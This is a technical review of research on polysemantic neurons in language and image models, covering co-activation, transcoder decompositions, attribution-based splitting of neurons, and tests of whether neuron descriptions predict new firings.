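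The most relevant result for polysemantic neurons comes from the features for the seven days of the week, which share a core set of neurons. Each day also has neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified these sets separately in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the model's scores for each day's name. Amplifying the core raised all seven scores by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Friday's own neurons raised "Friday" by 1.3 and lowered the other days by 1.6 to 2.9. The separation was less clean for Thursday, whose neurons also raised "Wednesday" slightly, and for Saturday, whose neurons also raised "Sunday".

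An observer can therefore infer from a core neuron's firing that the text concerns a day, and from the neurons firing with it which day. The co-activation hypothesis describes this kind of arrangement, but the meanings here are closely related, and most observers would say that the core neurons have a single meaning, "day of the week". The same thing is harder to show for a neuron with unrelated meanings.

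The main limitation is scale. Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 features for layers with thousands of neurons, so a feature may combine several concepts that the model represents separately. Barez and colleagues note that large-scale comparisons with sparse autoencoders are still limited. The published uses also don't give a full account of a layer. For example, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) factorises activations from text chosen for one concept, finds the neurons behind it, and edits their weights to erase the concept from the model.

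Coherent features can also miss much of a layer's activity. *DUNE* tests the same factorisation on the image model DINOv2, where AI judges ranked the resulting units as the most coherent of 12 alternatives. But those units reproduced only 57% of the variance in the original activations, and when the model used the reconstructed activations, its classification accuracy fell from 84.3% to 78.3%.

### The "red" case

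In Shabalin and Piotrowski's prompt about the Russian word for "red", the colour pole 7405⁺ fires most strongly, with an activation of 8.0, followed by the "red" and "transparent" pole 5039⁺ at 5.3. The spelling pole 10102⁺ ("red", "ted") reaches only 1.4. Two other spelling poles, 4137⁺ (the letter R) and 10100⁺ ("rid", "rig", "rip"), are also weakly active. The Russian word looks and sounds nothing like "red", so the three spelling poles may be responding to the English answer the model is about to give.

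One of their transcoders has features that fire on "red" alone. To see how these relate to 5039⁺, Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted that pole's 4,096 strongest firings on a map that places similar firings close together. The firings formed distinct clumps, including one for "red", one for "transparent" and "clear", and others for "display", "visible", "appear" and "redirect". The researchers then coloured each firing by which of four transcoder features was most active there. Two of the features were most active on "red", a third on transparency in the sense of openness and fairness, and the fourth on optical transparency, visibility and appearance.

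Next they tried to build what each "red" feature writes to the residual stream out of the write vectors of four neurons. The method they used, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the neuron that best matches the target, then the neuron that best matches what is left over, and so on. It gave

$$F_{28197}\approx 0.68\,N_{5039}^{+}+0.38\,N_{7405}^{+}+0.15\,N_{10100}^{+}+0.09\,N_{4137}^{+}$$

$$F_{29081}\approx 0.49\,N_{5039}^{+}+0.40\,N_{7405}^{+}+0.21\,N_{10102}^{+}+0.18\,N_{10100}^{+}$$

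The first combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's write direction, against 0.73 for 5039⁺ alone. The second has 0.78, against 0.58. The square of the cosine is the share of the direction that the neurons account for. It rises from 53% to 72% for the first feature and from 34% to 61% for the second. The best four of 10,240 random vectors would reach a cosine of about 0.15 with a random direction in a space of this size, so the match is far better than chance.

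The combinations also make sense, a little like a crossword clue. Few words other than "red" are both a colour and spelled like "rid" or "ted".

This result supports only limited conclusions. A transcoder has to reproduce the layer's output, which is a sum of write vectors, so a feature that fires on "red" will tend to write whatever the neurons active on "red" write. The reconstruction therefore confirms that a few neurons dominate the output on these tokens, but it doesn't show that the model treats the combination as a unit. The two "red" features also fire together, so they don't divide the firings into exclusive groups. The result also depends on the transcoder. In a public transcoder for the same layer, the features in the pruned circuit closely resembled the three single neurons, and the one for 5039⁺ mixed "red" with "transparent" just as the neuron does. Features that combine neurons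 are also the ones that tend to differ between training runs.

### A test on 50 neurons

To find out whether the "red" case is typical, Shabalin and Piotrowski randomly chose 50 neurons in the same layer that had at least 256 positive firings. They grouped each neuron's firings in several ways, including the k-means procedure above, and ran two tests with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge.

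In the *cluster match* test, the judge sees ten excerpts from each of two groups of the same neuron's firings and has to say which group a further excerpt belongs to. The *top neuron match* test uses the same task, but replaces each group's excerpts with text that strongly activates the four neurons most closely associated with the group, excluding the neuron under study. If those four neurons characterise the group well, the judge should be able to place the further excerpt using only their examples. Both tests have two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

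With k-means groups, the judge was right 93.3% of the time in the first test and 76.4% in the second. To compare the two, suppose that the judge recognises the answer in a share $q$ of trials and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$q+\tfrac12(1-q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=2\times\text{accuracy}-1.$$

This gives 87% for the group's own examples and 53% for the four neurons' examples. By this rough estimate, the four neurons' examples show about three-fifths of the differences that the judge could recognise from the group's own examples.

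The first result is good evidence that the groups differ in some recognisable way. The clustering used activations and the judge used only the text, so the result isn't circular. But the judge could have told the groups apart just as easily if they reflected language or topic instead of the neuron's meanings. The clustering would also divide the firings of a neuron with one broad meaning into 16 groups, and the judge might be able to tell many of these apart.

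The lower second figure has at least three possible explanations:

- Four neurons may be too few to identify some groups.
- The four neurons may be polysemantic themselves, so that their strongest examples show meanings that are irrelevant to the group.
- The four may identify the group only jointly. The judge saw what activates each neuron most, not text on which all four fire together. In the "red" case it would have seen various colour words and words like "ted" and "rig", and would have had to work out what they have in common.

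Because of the third possibility, the test may underestimate what a small set of neurons can do. A fairer version would show text on which the four neurons are active together but the neuron under study is inactive, so that the examples come from outside the group.

In another respect the test is too easy, because the judge only had to choose between two randomly selected groups. A researcher working out what a new firing means would have to choose among all of the neuron's groups. The second test is also the smaller of the two. Its reported standard error of 2.7 percentage points corresponds to about 250 judgements for k-means, or roughly five per neuron. That is enough to show that 76.4% is well above chance, but not which neurons the method works for.

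### Methods that favour small sets of neurons

If groups of firings correspond to small sets of neurons, a method that looks for such sets should do better than k-means, which doesn't. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained three modified transcoders to test this. The first starts each feature at a neuron's direction and is then trained as usual. The second gives each neuron 16 features that can fire only when that neuron is among the most active. The third adds a reward for features whose input and output directions are both close to combinations of the same four neurons.

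They used each transcoder to group firings, assigning every feature to the neuron it most resembles. They then grouped each of a neuron's firings under whichever of the neuron's features was most active at that token. For this to make sense, a feature should fire only when its neuron does, which they call *absorption*. They measured how often a feature's neuron was among the 128 most active when the feature fired, and how often at least one of the next three most similar neurons was.

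| How the firings were grouped | Cluster match | Top neuron match | Closest neuron active | One or more of the next three active |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| K-means | 93.3% | 76.4% | n/a | n/a |
| Ordinary transcoder | 93.7% | 73.1% | 64% | 77% |
| Public transcoder (fewer active features) | 87.0% | 69.4% | 63% | 75% |
| Rewarded for four-neuron features | 92.7% | 65.7% | 71% | 57% |
| Public transcoder (more active features) | 79.3% | 64.5% | not given | not given |
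| Started from neuron directions | 91.8% | 62.9% | 66% | 70% |
| Features tied to one neuron | 91.8% | 59.8% | 100% (by design) | 66% |

All three modified transcoders did worse than k-means and the ordinary transcoder on the top neuron match test. The gap between k-means and the ordinary transcoder is within sampling error, but the gaps between k-means and the modified versions are too large to attribute to chance.

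The absorption figures suggest a reason. By chance, a given neuron would be among the top 128 about 1% of the time, and at least one of three about 4% of the time, so the ordinary transcoder's features already fire together with several related neurons. The modifications reduced this for the second, third and fourth neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the reward for four-neuron features may have moved each feature closer to its top neuron and away from the other three. If so, the modifications made features more like single neurons, the opposite of what the test needed.

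Even so, the closest neuron was missing from the top 128 in about a third of the ordinary transcoder's feature firings, so many features are not subsets of one neuron's strong firings. The absorption measure also requires only one of the next three neurons to be active, whereas a set that identifies a concept jointly would need more of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge finding no connection between the k-means groups and the features that transcoders learn. We therefore can't yet generalise from the "red" case, in which features closely match groups of firings.

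### Two-word phrases and misleading probes

Another way to look for small sets of neurons is to start from a known concept and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it from a few neurons' activations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) did this for 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", in the Pythia family of language models. Each probe had to distinguish its phrase from text containing only one of the two words.

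They found many single neurons that did this almost perfectly. But on a much larger body of text, each of these neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The neuron for "prime factors" in the smallest model also fired on "International Coven", and 16 of its 20 strongest firings in 10 billion tokens of text were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Three such neurons together did much better. Each fires on "social security" and on many other things, sometimes more strongly. But their other triggers differ, so when Gurnee and colleagues added the three activations, the sum separated "social security" almost completely from every other combination of tokens they observed. To use invented numbers, if each neuron reached 4 on "social security" and 6 on some other phrase that the remaining two didn't respond to, the sum would be 12 for "social security" and 6 for each of the other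 phrases.

This is probably the clearest case of a few polysemantic neurons identifying a concept in a real language model. It is also a favourable case, because only one two-word phrase can end at any token, so the phrases can't interfere with each other as cat and chair did in the three-neuron code.

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 1,500 common phrases and the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. Half of the examples for each phrase contained it, a quarter lacked its first word and a quarter lacked its second. They report that neurons reached a mean AUC of 0.988, where AUC is the probability that an example with the phrase scores higher than one without it. In their layer-by-layer results, single neurons score between 0.85 and 0.89 and sets of eight score between 0.98 and 0.99, so the mean of 0.988 is about what eight neurons achieve together.

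They then found the excerpt of ordinary text that most strongly activated the best single neuron for each phrase. That excerpt contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the best features of a public transcoder.

The two results are compatible because researchers score a probe only on the examples they give it. Suppose a phrase occurs 3,000 times in a billion tokens, and a neuron fires on all 3,000 occurrences and also on 1% of all other tokens. The neuron would have an AUC of about 0.995 when tested against a random sample of other tokens. But it would also fire on about 10 million other tokens, so only 0.03% of its firings would be on the phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found a real but less extreme case, a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, although titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were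 mostly section headings, which were rare enough in the test data to have little effect on the score.

A probe that succeeds with several neurons can also mislead, because it may need all of them even if none resolves an ambiguity in another. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a concept like "athlete" might be detected by combining separate neurons for footballers, tennis players and so on. Each of those neurons could have one clear meaning, and usually only one would fire for a given person. One way to distinguish this case from disambiguation is to check whether the neurons fire together on the same examples.

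The near-zero figure is weaker evidence against the co-activation hypothesis than it may seem. If a neuron responds to hundreds of phrases, its strongest example will almost always contain one of the other phrases, and under the hypothesis such a neuron can't be read alone. It would be more informative to check whether the strongest examples for a *combination* of eight neurons contain the phrase. Gurnee and colleagues' sum of three neurons passed a test of this kind for "social security", but Shabalin and Piotrowski applied their test only to single neurons.

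Some meanings may also depend on diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons, but this has not been tested. K-means could still find such groups because it compares whole layers, but a list of four neurons would describe them badly. This is one possible explanation for getting 93.3% in the first test and 76.4% in the second. Showing the judge examples from a hundred neurons would hardly help. A more practical approach would be a numerical test that sorts a neuron's firings by meaning from the text alone, then measures how accurately the 4, 16, 64 or 256 most informative neighbours predict the group of a new firing.

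## Grouping firings by the surrounding circuit

A polysemantic neuron's firing is caused by earlier parts of the network, not by other neurons in the same layer. Several methods therefore group a neuron's firings by what caused them, and some also consider how the neuron's output affects later parts of the network.

### Active together and working together

Even an upstream neuron can be strongly active and contribute almost nothing to a firing. Suppose a neuron fires on dogs and on mazes, and receives input from three neurons in the previous layer. The first responds to fur and the second to parallel lines, each with a weight of 1. The third responds to grass and has a weight of 0.1. Each one contributes its activation multiplied by its weight:

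| Image | Activations (fur, lines, grass) | Contributions (fur, lines, grass) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | (4, 0, 9) | (4, 0, 0.9) |
| Dog on a sofa | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Hedge maze on a lawn | (0, 4, 9) | (0, 4, 0.9) |
| Maze in a puzzle book | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |

If we sort these images into two groups by activations, the two lawn images go together, because the dog on a lawn and the maze on a lawn are 5.7 apart, while the two dogs are 9 apart. If we sort them by contributions, the two dogs (0.9 apart) go together, and so do the two mazes.

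Attribution is the general name for scoring how much each part of a network contributed to a result. A common version multiplies an activation by a gradient:

$$R_i=A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Here $A_k$ is the activation of the neuron under study, $A_i$ is that of an upstream neuron, and the derivative measures how much $A_k$ would change if $A_i$ changed slightly. For a simple neuron that is firing, the derivative is the weight, which gives the contributions in the table. The upstream activations therefore still contain all the information needed to separate dogs from mazes, but telling which activations matter requires the weights.

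Upstream neurons' contributions are harder to score when the neuron they feed is gated, as in most current language models. When a gated neuron fires strongly, its activation is roughly the product of a gate value and a second value. Suppose one upstream neuron supplies the whole gate value of 3 and another supplies the whole second value of 2. The activation is 6, and the formula gives each upstream neuron a score of 6, because removing either would reduce the activation to zero. The scores add up to twice the activation, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

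*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) describes two ways components can be active together without working together. They may share an upstream driver but contribute little to the output, or they may all add a similar signal that the rest of the network cancels. Xu clustered attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by when each one focused sharply on a single token. Xu then tested whether a cluster mattered by switching it off and comparing the damage with that from switching off random sets of heads.

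In two dense models with about a billion parameters each, removing the clusters of attention heads did more damage than removing random heads. One of these results is weaker evidence because the intact model was right only 1% of the time on the task. In a mixture-of-experts model, the clustering signal was about three standard deviations above chance, but removing the cluster improved the model's predictions. These experiments didn't measure how often the problem arises with neurons, but clustering neurons by co-activation could lead to the same mistake.

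### Splitting a neuron into virtual neurons

PURE, the 2024 method of Dreyer and colleagues, groups firings by attribution. They applied it to three sizes of the image classifier ResNet, in the layer just before the final classification. For each neuron, they did the following:

1. Take the 100 test images that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each image, calculate the attribution of every neuron in the previous layer to this neuron's activation.
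3. Sort the 100 lists of attributions with k-means, usually into two groups.
4. Treat the centre of each group as a "virtual" neuron with its own circuit.
5. For a new image, calculate the attributions and choose the virtual neuron with the closest centre.

The last step is the kind of assignment rule that a reliable characterisation needs, but it uses upstream neurons instead of those in the same layer. Dreyer and colleagues tested only how well the method grouped the original 100 images, not how accurately it assigns new ones.

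The method separated lipstick images from wild boar images for the ResNet50 neuron described earlier, and printed letters from killer whales for neuron 1381. Neuron 141 seems to have three meanings, so the method could not separate them properly with two groups.

To score the groups, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron. They then passed the crops through CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers so that similar images have similar lists. If $\rho^{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between crops in the same group and $\rho^{\text{inter}}$ the average distance between crops in different groups, a good grouping makes

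$$\rho^{\text{inter}}-\rho^{\text{intra}}$$

large. PURE scored better than clustering by activations in the neuron's own layer, the approach that O'Mahony and colleagues had proposed. It came close to a third method, which clustered the crops themselves with the image model DINOv2 and which Dreyer and colleagues regard as close to ideal visual separation. PURE also beat activation clustering in all three networks and for every number of groups from two to five.

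Neuron 1028 responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of the images that activate it also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the activity of other neurons in the layer. Activation clustering therefore treats the images as different, even though the aeroplanes and boats have little to do with why neuron 1028 fired.

But the comparison somewhat favoured PURE. CLIP was given only the crops, which excluded the background that had misled activation clustering. PURE also used the previous layer, whereas activation clustering used the neuron's own layer. Clustering the raw activations of the previous layer would show how much of the improvement comes from attribution.

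CLIP's groupings are also not always right. Neuron 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, so a method that correctly kept them together would score lower. This resembles the dispute over cats and cars. If the same upstream neurons make neuron 271 fire in both cases, that is some independent evidence for a single meaning.

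Attributions can also be misleading. When many of a neuron's 100 images showed the same kind of object, such as lacewing insects, their attributions were so similar that the method grouped the images by object class. These groups did not match CLIP's grouping of the crops.

In ResNet-50, dividing the images into two groups made a large difference for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons. When Dreyer and colleagues used more groups, the distance between groups often fell, which they take as a sign that most neurons have roughly one meaning.

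### Splitting a channel by rewriting its weights

PURE's virtual neurons exist only in the researcher's analysis. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) turns them into actual parts of the network by splitting channels. A channel in an image network is a set of copies of one neuron, all with the same weights, that cover different positions in the image. Once a channel is split, researchers can use ordinary tools such as feature visualisation on each part. Without the split, feature visualisation tends to mix the channel's meanings or show only one of them.

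The method relies on different concepts having different activation patterns in the previous layer. Hesse and colleagues first look for channels that matter to the network's decisions about at least two object classes. For each class, they average the attributions from the previous layer to the channel over all the training images. If the averages for two classes have a cosine similarity below a chosen threshold of 0.5, they count the channel as polysemantic. Channel 1660 of ResNet-50 mattered for digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its averages for the two classes had a similarity of 0.47.

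They then sort the channel's incoming weights into those that matter mainly for the first class ($\mathbf{w}_1$), those that matter mainly for the second ($\mathbf{w}_2$), and the rest ($\mathbf{w}_0$). Three new channels replace the original. One uses $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_0$, another uses $\mathbf{w}_2$ and $\mathbf{w}_0$, and a third uses $\mathbf{w}_0$ alone. For any input $\mathbf{x}$ from the previous layer,

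$$(\mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_0)\cdot\mathbf{x}+(\mathbf{w}_2+\mathbf{w}_0)\cdot\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{w}_0\cdot\mathbf{x}=(\mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_2+\mathbf{w}_0)\cdot\mathbf{x}.$$

The third channel removes the part that the first two count twice, so the three channels add up to exactly what the original channel computed and the network's output doesn't change. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, only approximates the original activations.

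Hesse and colleagues split every channel that met their definition in the layer and tested the new channels on images they had not used for the splitting. Each new channel was about as active as the original on images of its own class (114% and 125% on average), and its activation was slightly negative on images of the other class (−9% or −21% of the original's). The third channel's activation was close to zero, so the shared weights mattered little on these images.

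This is good evidence that upstream patterns can separate two meanings, because the groups came from the images' class labels and not from clustering the activations. It can't show how often this works, since Hesse and colleagues tested only channels whose upstream patterns already differed. If a channel responded to clocks and cauliflowers through the same upstream channels, the two averages would be similar, so the channel would not meet the definition and the method would not split it.

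The method also can't find meanings that don't correspond to different object classes, such as two unrelated parts of the same object. Hesse and colleagues therefore expect it to work better in late layers, where concepts are closer to whole objects. They have applied it only to pairs of concepts, though they suggest repeated splitting could handle more. Even channel 1660 did not separate perfectly. Faint cauliflower patterns remained in the visualisation of the clock channel, perhaps because the two new channels still share many weights.

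### Subcircuits and modes

Tigges and colleagues applied the idea to a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. PURE traces a firing back one layer, but they trace both how upstream neurons drive it and how downstream neurons use its output. They call this surrounding part of the network a subcircuit. They use the subcircuits to identify the neuron's computational function, meaning what it is computing, and cluster them into modes. Each mode is a group of firings in which the neuron plays the same role.

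Tigges and colleagues put a neuron's function ahead of the similarity of the texts that activate it. This can change the number of meanings a neuron has. For example, one Llama neuron promotes "John" after prompts about both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. Upstream attributions alone might well separate these firings, because quite different text leads to each, but a method that also considers what the neuron does could group them together. Conversely, two firings on similar text could belong to different modes if they affected later neurons differently.

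Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode with a far larger causal effect than the rest. The others have a few modes. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode about tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic. They supplement the mode counts with random-direction baselines, tests of written descriptions, and two case studies of how the model distinguishes a neuron's meanings.

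Whether a neuron counts as having mostly one mode depends on the causal importance of its modes, which can differ from their frequency. Suppose 10% of a neuron's firings belong to a second mode, and each has a tenth of the effect of a firing in the main mode. The second mode then accounts for only about 1% of the neuron's total effect. Ignoring it would be reasonable when explaining the model's overall behaviour, but assuming that every firing belonged to the main mode would be wrong for 10% of firings.

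The results mainly concern strong firings. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In a related test, they kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the expert blocks chosen for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. As inneratom-ai points out, this test left one always-active block untouched, and all the figures come from one model.

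The neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B might have fewer modes than those in a dense model, because it is a mixture-of-experts model and its router sends them a narrower range of input. The October audit quoted in *I Can See Everything* examined a dense model, Qwen3-32B, but it counted "jobs" and used a different procedure, so it isn't a second measurement of the number of modes.

### Neurons that recur in the same circuits

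One could also start from the circuits and ask which neurons keep appearing in them together. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B with 10 million prompts. At the last token of each prompt, they scored every neuron by

$$\left|h\,\frac{\partial\log p(\hat y)}{\partial h}\right|$$

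where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $p(\hat y)$ the probability of the model's preferred next token. This is again activation times gradient, but it measures the neuron's influence on the output instead of an upstream neuron's influence on a firing.

For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They linked two neurons if the pair appeared together at least eight standard deviations more often than their individual frequencies would predict. If two neurons were each in the top five on 10,000 of the 10 million prompts, chance alone would put them together on about 10, and they would need about 36 joint appearances to be linked. An algorithm then divided the resulting network into "communities" of up to 128 neurons.

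One community includes six neurons, in six different layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed the researchers' causal tests, 99.7% ended in "an". Removing the six neurons changed the probability of the model's preferred next token by 0.42 on average. Removing almost everything else in those six layers changed it by only 0.08. Another community promotes "each" only when it is part of the phrase "each other", so communities can distinguish between uses of the same word.

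Communities of this kind explained at least one layer's contribution to the prediction on 10.3% of new prompts, and the contributions of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Many computations may therefore not involve small recurring groups of neurons, though the search may have missed some of these groups.

These communities show which neurons work together, but they don't directly sort a polysemantic neuron's firings. A single run of the algorithm puts each neuron in only one community. Shilov and colleagues pooled runs at six levels of detail, so a neuron can end up in several communities. The extra communities come from changing the level of detail, not from looking for the neuron's separate meanings.

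### Circuits or neighbours

Grouping firings by neighbours takes much less computation than grouping them by upstream attribution. One pass over a text records the activations of every neuron in a layer, and researchers can reuse that record for all of them. Upstream attribution needs a separate calculation for each firing of each neuron. Dreyer and colleagues describe the extra work as slight, which is true for one neuron, but analysing 4,096 firings of every pole in Gemma 3 4B would take about 2.9 billion such calculations. Shilov and colleagues need only one backward calculation per prompt to score every neuron's influence on the output, but these scores don't explain why a particular neuron fired.

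Circuit grouping also depends on the attribution method, whereas activations are measured directly. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), two methods agreed on 42 of the 50 most important neurons but only 356 of the top 1,024. Both methods ranked neurons by their influence on the model's output, but upstream attribution could well behave similarly. If so, groups that differ in their few largest contributors should be fairly robust to the choice of method, while groups that differ in hundreds of small contributions may change with it.

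Shilov and colleagues checked their scores against neurons that other researchers had identified in arithmetic tasks using a different method. The 40 neurons with the highest average scores on arithmetic prompts included between 60.7% and 93.3% of the previously identified ones. This overlap is reassuring for strong, well-understood mechanisms, but less so for the unfamiliar ones researchers hope to discover.

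A behaviour may not have a single correct circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that different groups of neurons can each be sufficient for the same behaviour, more often when the model's confidence in its answer is low. It also reports that two standard ways of removing neurons, setting their activations to zero and replacing them with activations from other inputs, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Two careful researchers could therefore assign the same firing to different circuits.

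The two approaches also make different mistakes. Neighbours in the same layer reflect everything in the input, so grouping by them can separate firings by language, topic or background. Upstream attribution is largely unaffected by these, but it can split one meaning into several groups when it reaches the neuron through different upstream neurons. For example, Cammarata's neuron for "diy" might respond to the abbreviation through upstream neurons that detect letters and to "do it yourself" through others that detect phrases. Attribution would then produce two groups even if later layers treated them identically. Tracing the downstream circuit as well, as Tigges and colleagues do, should help.

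Dreyer and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit is only as interpretable as its parts. If one upstream neuron responded to both dogs and mazes and drove the firing in both cases, the attributions would look the same, and the ambiguity would now lie in the upstream neuron. The downstream neuron's neighbours might still distinguish the two cases, because they can respond to other information in the same incoming state.

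We don't yet know which approach works better in language models. Dreyer and colleagues compared the two in image classifiers, while the 50-neuron test by Shabalin and Piotrowski covered k-means and transcoders but not upstream attribution. It would be easy to adapt their test so that the judge sees text that activates a group's four largest upstream contributors instead of its four closest neighbours. If the judge then did better than the 76.4% achieved with neighbours, the extra work of tracing the circuit would be easier to justify.

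## Whether the descriptions predict new firings

However a method groups a neuron's firings, its descriptions of the groups should predict how the neuron responds to text that wasn't used to write them. Single descriptions of neurons usually predicted this poorly. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only a little over 1,000 descriptions (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8 when GPT-4 used them to predict activations. OpenAI's researchers suggested that some neurons might represent too many distinct concepts for a short description to capture. Several later methods therefore write one description for each meaning.

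A good score for a single description doesn't prove that a neuron has a single meaning. *DUNE* splits three neurons in layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M into 19 to 24 subunits each. A single description of neuron 139, which responds to web styling and conversational prose, scored 0.64 in an automated test. A single description of neuron 543 scored 0.93, even though that neuron responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, which seem just as different. Perhaps the description was broad enough to cover both kinds of text, or perhaps most of the test excerpts were of one kind.

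### Goodfire's four tests

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write short descriptions of those neurons. They evaluated the descriptions with four tests: detection, simulation, input synthesis and mode classification.

In the detection test, a judge model reads a description and decides whether the neuron fires in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the passages where the neuron didn't fire were random text, but these are easy to rule out. Few random passages would mention any American state, so the judge might do equally well if a neuron about Colorado were wrongly described as "western states". Passages about Utah would be a better check.

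A judge with 95% accuracy can also have low precision. Suppose that a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and that the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. The judge would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495, so the neuron would fire in only 16% of the flagged passages.

The simulation test is more demanding, because the judge has to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token. Tigges and colleagues measure how much of the damage from switching the neuron off these predicted activations can repair. The score can be written as

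$$R=\frac{L_{\text{off}}-L_{\text{sim}}}{L_{\text{off}}-L_{\text{best}}}$$

where $L_{\text{off}}$ is the model's prediction error with the neuron switched off, $L_{\text{sim}}$ the error with the simulated activations, and $L_{\text{best}}$ the error after the best repair possible in the test. They report a score of 73% for strong activations. This is a share of the *repairable* damage. If switching off a neuron raised the error from 2.000 to 2.010, and the best possible repair brought it back to 2.002, a score of 73% would mean undoing 58% of the total damage.

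I think this is the best evidence that the descriptions are informative, since a judge couldn't use a vague description to identify which token matters. But the score gives most weight to the firings that most affect the model's predictions, so a description could leave out a rare meaning and its score would barely fall.

In input synthesis, a model uses the description to write text that should activate the neuron. This text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is unlikely unless the description had identified something that drives the neuron. However, text about any one of the neuron's meanings is enough to pass, so the test can't detect an incomplete description.

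Mode classification matters most for polysemantic neurons, because it involves identifying which of a neuron's modes (groups of firings in which it plays the same role in the circuit) a firing belongs to. It is also the only one of the four without a score among the paper's headline results. Any score would have to be compared with the share of firings in the most common mode. If that mode contained 95% of a neuron's firings, a judge who always chose it would be 95% accurate without distinguishing between modes. Averaging accuracy across modes would reveal this, since the same judge would score 50% on a neuron with two modes.

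### A rare meaning

The neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado" mode shows how easily an incomplete description can pass. If a mode accounts for a share $p$ of a neuron's firings, the chance that a random sample of $n$ firings misses it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a mode accounted for 1% of a neuron's firings (an invented figure), a random sample of 20 firings would miss it 82% of the time, a sample of 100 would miss it 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 would miss it about 5% of the time. Looking at only the strongest firings may be worse. If the neuron always fired more weakly on tornadoes than on Colorado, the top 20 firings would include no tornadoes unless the corpus mentioned Colorado fewer than 20 times.

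A description that mentioned only Colorado could do well on detection, simulation and synthesis, but it would mislead anyone who used it to interpret a firing in an article about a storm in Kansas. Neurons for weather would probably be active there too, so the co-active neurons could help in cases like this.

The two meanings may be somewhat related. "Colorado" and "tornado" have the same ending, and Colorado has tornadoes. That would fit Cammarata's idea that neurons develop new meanings from old ones, but it doesn't make "Colorado" a good prediction of when the neuron fires.

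### Grouping by text

The simplest alternative to co-active neurons is to group the passages themselves. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, did this for neurons and sparse autoencoder features, as follows:

1. Run the model on web text in excerpts of 512 tokens, and average the neuron's activation over each excerpt.
2. Take 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1% of these averages.
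3. Use a separate model to represent each excerpt as a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists, and sort the lists into five groups with k-means.
4. Show a language model the 20 most active excerpts from each group, with the most active tokens marked, and have it describe what they have in common.

Each description was tested on ten new texts that a language model wrote to fit it. The score is the AUC, which here is the probability that one of the new texts activates the neuron more strongly than one of 1,000 random control texts. A useless description would score about 0.5.

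| Units tested | Earlier single description | Average of the five | Best of the five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma autoencoder features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the best of the five descriptions. But if a neuron has five meanings, all five descriptions should predict when it fires, so the average matters more. For the Llama neurons, the best description scores 0.71 and all five average 0.52, so the other four average about 0.47, which is no better than guessing. For GPT-2 XL, the other four average 0.60.

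Choosing the best of five descriptions also raises the score by chance. If each description were tested on ten texts that activated the neuron independently of one another, the best of five meaningless descriptions would score about 0.61 on average. Texts on the same subject will often activate the neuron to a similar degree, which can raise the chance score further. The result for GPT-2 XL is too high for luck to explain, but part of the improvement for Llama may be luck.

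Kopf and colleagues checked that their descriptions contain some information. When they shuffled the excerpts between groups, or assigned descriptions at random, the AUC fell close to chance. They also found that using more groups raised the best score but lowered the average, because it split coherent patterns between groups.

The averaging in step 1 is probably one weakness. A neuron that reaches 10 on one token and 0 on the other 511 has an average activation of only 0.02, so PRISM tends to select excerpts with widespread moderate activity. It then groups whole excerpts by content, which works better for neurons that respond to a topic than for those that respond to a word. These choices may be one reason for the low scores on Llama.

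*NeuronScope* also starts from strongly activating texts. One language-model agent drafts a broad explanation of what the texts have in common, and another breaks it into small conditions. A clustering algorithm groups the conditions by meaning. Another agent then revises one explanation per group based on its score, which is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out text.

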